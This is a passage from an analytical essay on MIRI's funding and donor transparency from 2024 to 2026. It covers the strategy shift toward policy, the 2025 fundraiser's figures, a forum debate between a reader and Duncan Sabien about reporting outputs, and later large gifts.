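Buterin was also giving away far larger sums at the time. According to *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, he gave tokens with a face value of about $1 billion to a Covid relief fund in India and $330 million to an anti-ageing nonprofit, though the tokens' price fell sharply once the news spread. Some effective altruists wondered whether they had influenced his giving. One of them, Greg Colbourn, was unsure in *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* whether they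 could claim any credit.

### The strategy of 2024

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood it far better. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously that year than MIRI had expected. Bourgon thought even the new plan was very unlikely to work, but he knew of no plan with a better chance.

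One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. Donors had a similar reason to hesitate, since MIRI was asking them to support work quite different from the mathematics that had impressed Habryka and Toner. But MIRI also had a record in communication, which Open Philanthropy had credited even in 2016 and which arguably suited the new strategy better than the old one.

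The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal umbrella, with separate, restricted funding. Donors could then have paid for agent foundations without also paying for communications. Instead, the researchers had to raise their own money. In August, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for more than a month and had not yet found funding.

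MIRI planned to hold a fundraiser at the end of 2024 but put it off. Alex Vermeer (2024) wrote in *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* that MIRI still had $16 million, enough for just over two years, because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. Vermeer did not know how many of the people who had funded alignment research would also fund communications and policy, and he invited donations partly to find out.

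A reader complained that the update contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that it was light on details, and said MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, setting up teams and starting long projects that it would announce later. The staff member also said it was reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal the following year. This was a better answer than donors had received about the private research, because it told them roughly when they would have something to judge.

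### What donors could now read

The largest of these projects was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's governance researchers also published a research agenda and a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

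Donors could read all of this, as well as what other people thought of it. Clara Collier reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine and found it less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing. She objected that they had reached the same conclusions even though modern AI systems are completely different from the ones Yudkowsky had imagined in 2008. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the argument had always depended on how capable the system was and how precisely anyone could specify its goals, not on how people built it. Donors could follow this dispute without being mathematicians, but nobody could have had a similar public dispute about the private research.

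Donors still could not easily tell whether the work was having any effect. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but it did not name them. Much of the policy work happens in private conversations like these, so donors again had to take MIRI's word for how they went, though they could watch what politicians said and did afterwards. MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence and wanted to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication worked.

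### The fundraiser of 2025

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million. It had about $10 million, so it set a target of $6 million and a more ambitious target of $10 million, which would let it hire faster and try more projects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations dollar for dollar. The match doubled the value of those donations and showed donors that a specialist funder thought MIRI worth supporting. But the fund recommended 89 organisations for support in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

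MIRI raised $1,802,437 from donors and received the full match, for a total of about $3.4 million. This was 57% of its main target, though MIRI called it the strongest fundraising result in its history. More than 70% of the donations came on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day of the year.

About 350 donors gave, almost the same number as in 2018, but the average donation rose from about $2,700 to about $5,100. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money and the 195 new donors gave the rest, so at least some of MIRI's past supporters were willing to fund its new work. MIRI also benefited from a bestselling book, a large matching grant and six more years of public interest in AI, so the larger total can't simply be credited to its greater openness.

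### A request for more detail

When MIRI posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budget over the previous several years. The reader understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work because of information hazards, but thought that withholding it, while perhaps a reasonable way to raise money from large private donors, was a poor way to raise money from the public.

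The reader suggested that, for projects it could not describe, MIRI might still say how many hours staff had worked on them, what type of project they were, whether they were still going, and whether they had led to anything. The reader did not ask MIRI to reveal anything dangerous.

Sabien replied as an employee, without claiming to speak for the whole institute. Sabien agreed with the reader about the reason for the nondisclosure policy, but gave different reasons for MIRI's not publishing complete lists of outputs and spending. MIRI published some lists, and some budget figures in some years, but Sabien wrote that it wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. It also wanted to avoid favouring projects whose benefits were easy to explain.

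Sabien distinguished two kinds of donor. The first is happy to fund a range of experiments aimed at reducing the danger from superintelligence, knowing that many will fail and a few may succeed spectacularly. The second wants to buy a specific, known product. MIRI was asking only the first kind for money, and Sabien thought the second kind should give it less. MIRI had posted on a forum full of the second kind mainly to reach the few readers who liked its approach, and because the two communities shared a long history.

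The reader was not satisfied and asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, and what the past projects showed about the team's ability to carry out future ones. Other charities, such as Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, also changed direction often or ran unusual projects. They still had to answer such questions if they wanted money from donors who cared about effectiveness.

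In a second reply, Sabien defended the failed research push of 2020 and 2021 and counted the agent foundations team and the book as clear successes. Sabien's main lessons were that projects need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that smaller, clearer projects succeed more often. MIRI usually decided whether a project was worth doing and then looked for the resources, sometimes from allies willing to fund that project, rather than dividing a fixed budget.

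Sabien could offer outsiders little help in evaluating future projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never tried before. Different people had led its projects, and so many had come and gone that Sabien compared MIRI to the ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replaced every plank. This candid account weakens the case for giving on the basis of MIRI's track record, since past successes are less useful for predicting what MIRI will do next if the people responsible for them have left.

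Sabien was right that demands for evidence can distort an organisation's choices. MIRI had few visible results at the end of 2024, partly because it was working on the book, which became its best-known success. A donor who insisted on visible results every December might have stopped giving just before the book came out, and staff who feared losing such donors might have chosen a quicker project.

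But the reader was asking mainly about the past, and an organisation can report what it did with last year's money without promising to do anything similar next year. Sabien's explanation also removed the best excuse for not reporting, because if fear of information hazards was not why the detail was missing, MIRI could have supplied more without making anyone less safe.

Such a report would be useful even to a donor who expects most projects to fail. Suppose a donor thinks MIRI's projects succeed at a rate of either 5% or 1%, and considers the two rates equally likely. Twenty projects would all fail with a probability of 36% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower, so if they do all fail, the donor's confidence in the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 30%. If at least one succeeds, it should rise to about 78%. Without a list of projects, the donor will hear about the successes but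 cannot tell how many attempts they took.

The reader therefore had the better argument about reporting. Sabien was right that someone who needs a detailed account before donating should not donate to MIRI, and it was honest to say so. But someone can be glad to back unlikely projects and still want to know how the last ones went, so Sabien's two kinds of donor leave out many of the people MIRI might have persuaded.

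### MIRI's position in 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's $6 million target. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what the fundraiser's 350 donors had given in total. The two gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

Open Philanthropy's grant of February 2020 had also been far larger than the amount raised in the fundraiser just before it. MIRI said it had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, so there is no reason to think it had misled anyone in December. But the small donors who stretched to meet the target could not have known that their money would soon make little difference to MIRI's reserves.

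Moskovitz's gift does not show that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has resumed its support. MIRI thanked Moskovitz personally and did not mention Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tuna co-founded the grantmaker, and their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. But MIRI did not report Moskovitz's reasons or say whether anyone at Coefficient Giving had assessed MIRI's plans. By contrast, Open Philanthropy published pages of explanation for its $500,000 grant in 2016, which was also Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

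MIRI's lists of donors do not settle the question either. MIRI's *Top Contributors* once listed Open Philanthropy's total as $14,758,050, and MIRI later raised it to $15,925,143 without explaining the difference. The totals include matching funds that a donor's gifts attracted, so the extra $1.17 million may not be a new grant. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists a new anonymous Ethereum investor who gave at least $500,000 in 2026 and who may be the donor of the $2.9 million.

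Most of what MIRI now produces is public. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news and commentary service, and reported that the governance team had written six new papers for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. It also mentioned a survey of people's views before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. This is the kind of evidence the reader had asked for, but MIRI gave no figures and said only that the talk had "made waves".

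Outsiders can now criticise MIRI's work as soon as it appears. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign about superintelligence with the agency Don't Panic. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the advertisement never defined superintelligence or explained why it might kill everyone, so it would persuade few people who did not already know the argument. Another commenter thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrusted AI companies. MIRI can use such criticism in its next campaign, and donors can watch the advertisement and judge the criticism for themselves.

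In its 2025 appeal, MIRI said it continued to support "a small amount" of alignment research by its own staff. It did not say whether that work was still nondisclosed-by-default. Sabien recalled when MIRI had adopted the policy but did not say whether it had ended. If the policy is still in force, it affects much less of a donor's money than it used to. MIRI budgeted about $2.3 million for research in 2026, out of roughly $8 million in total, and the research budget included most of its governance work, which it publishes.
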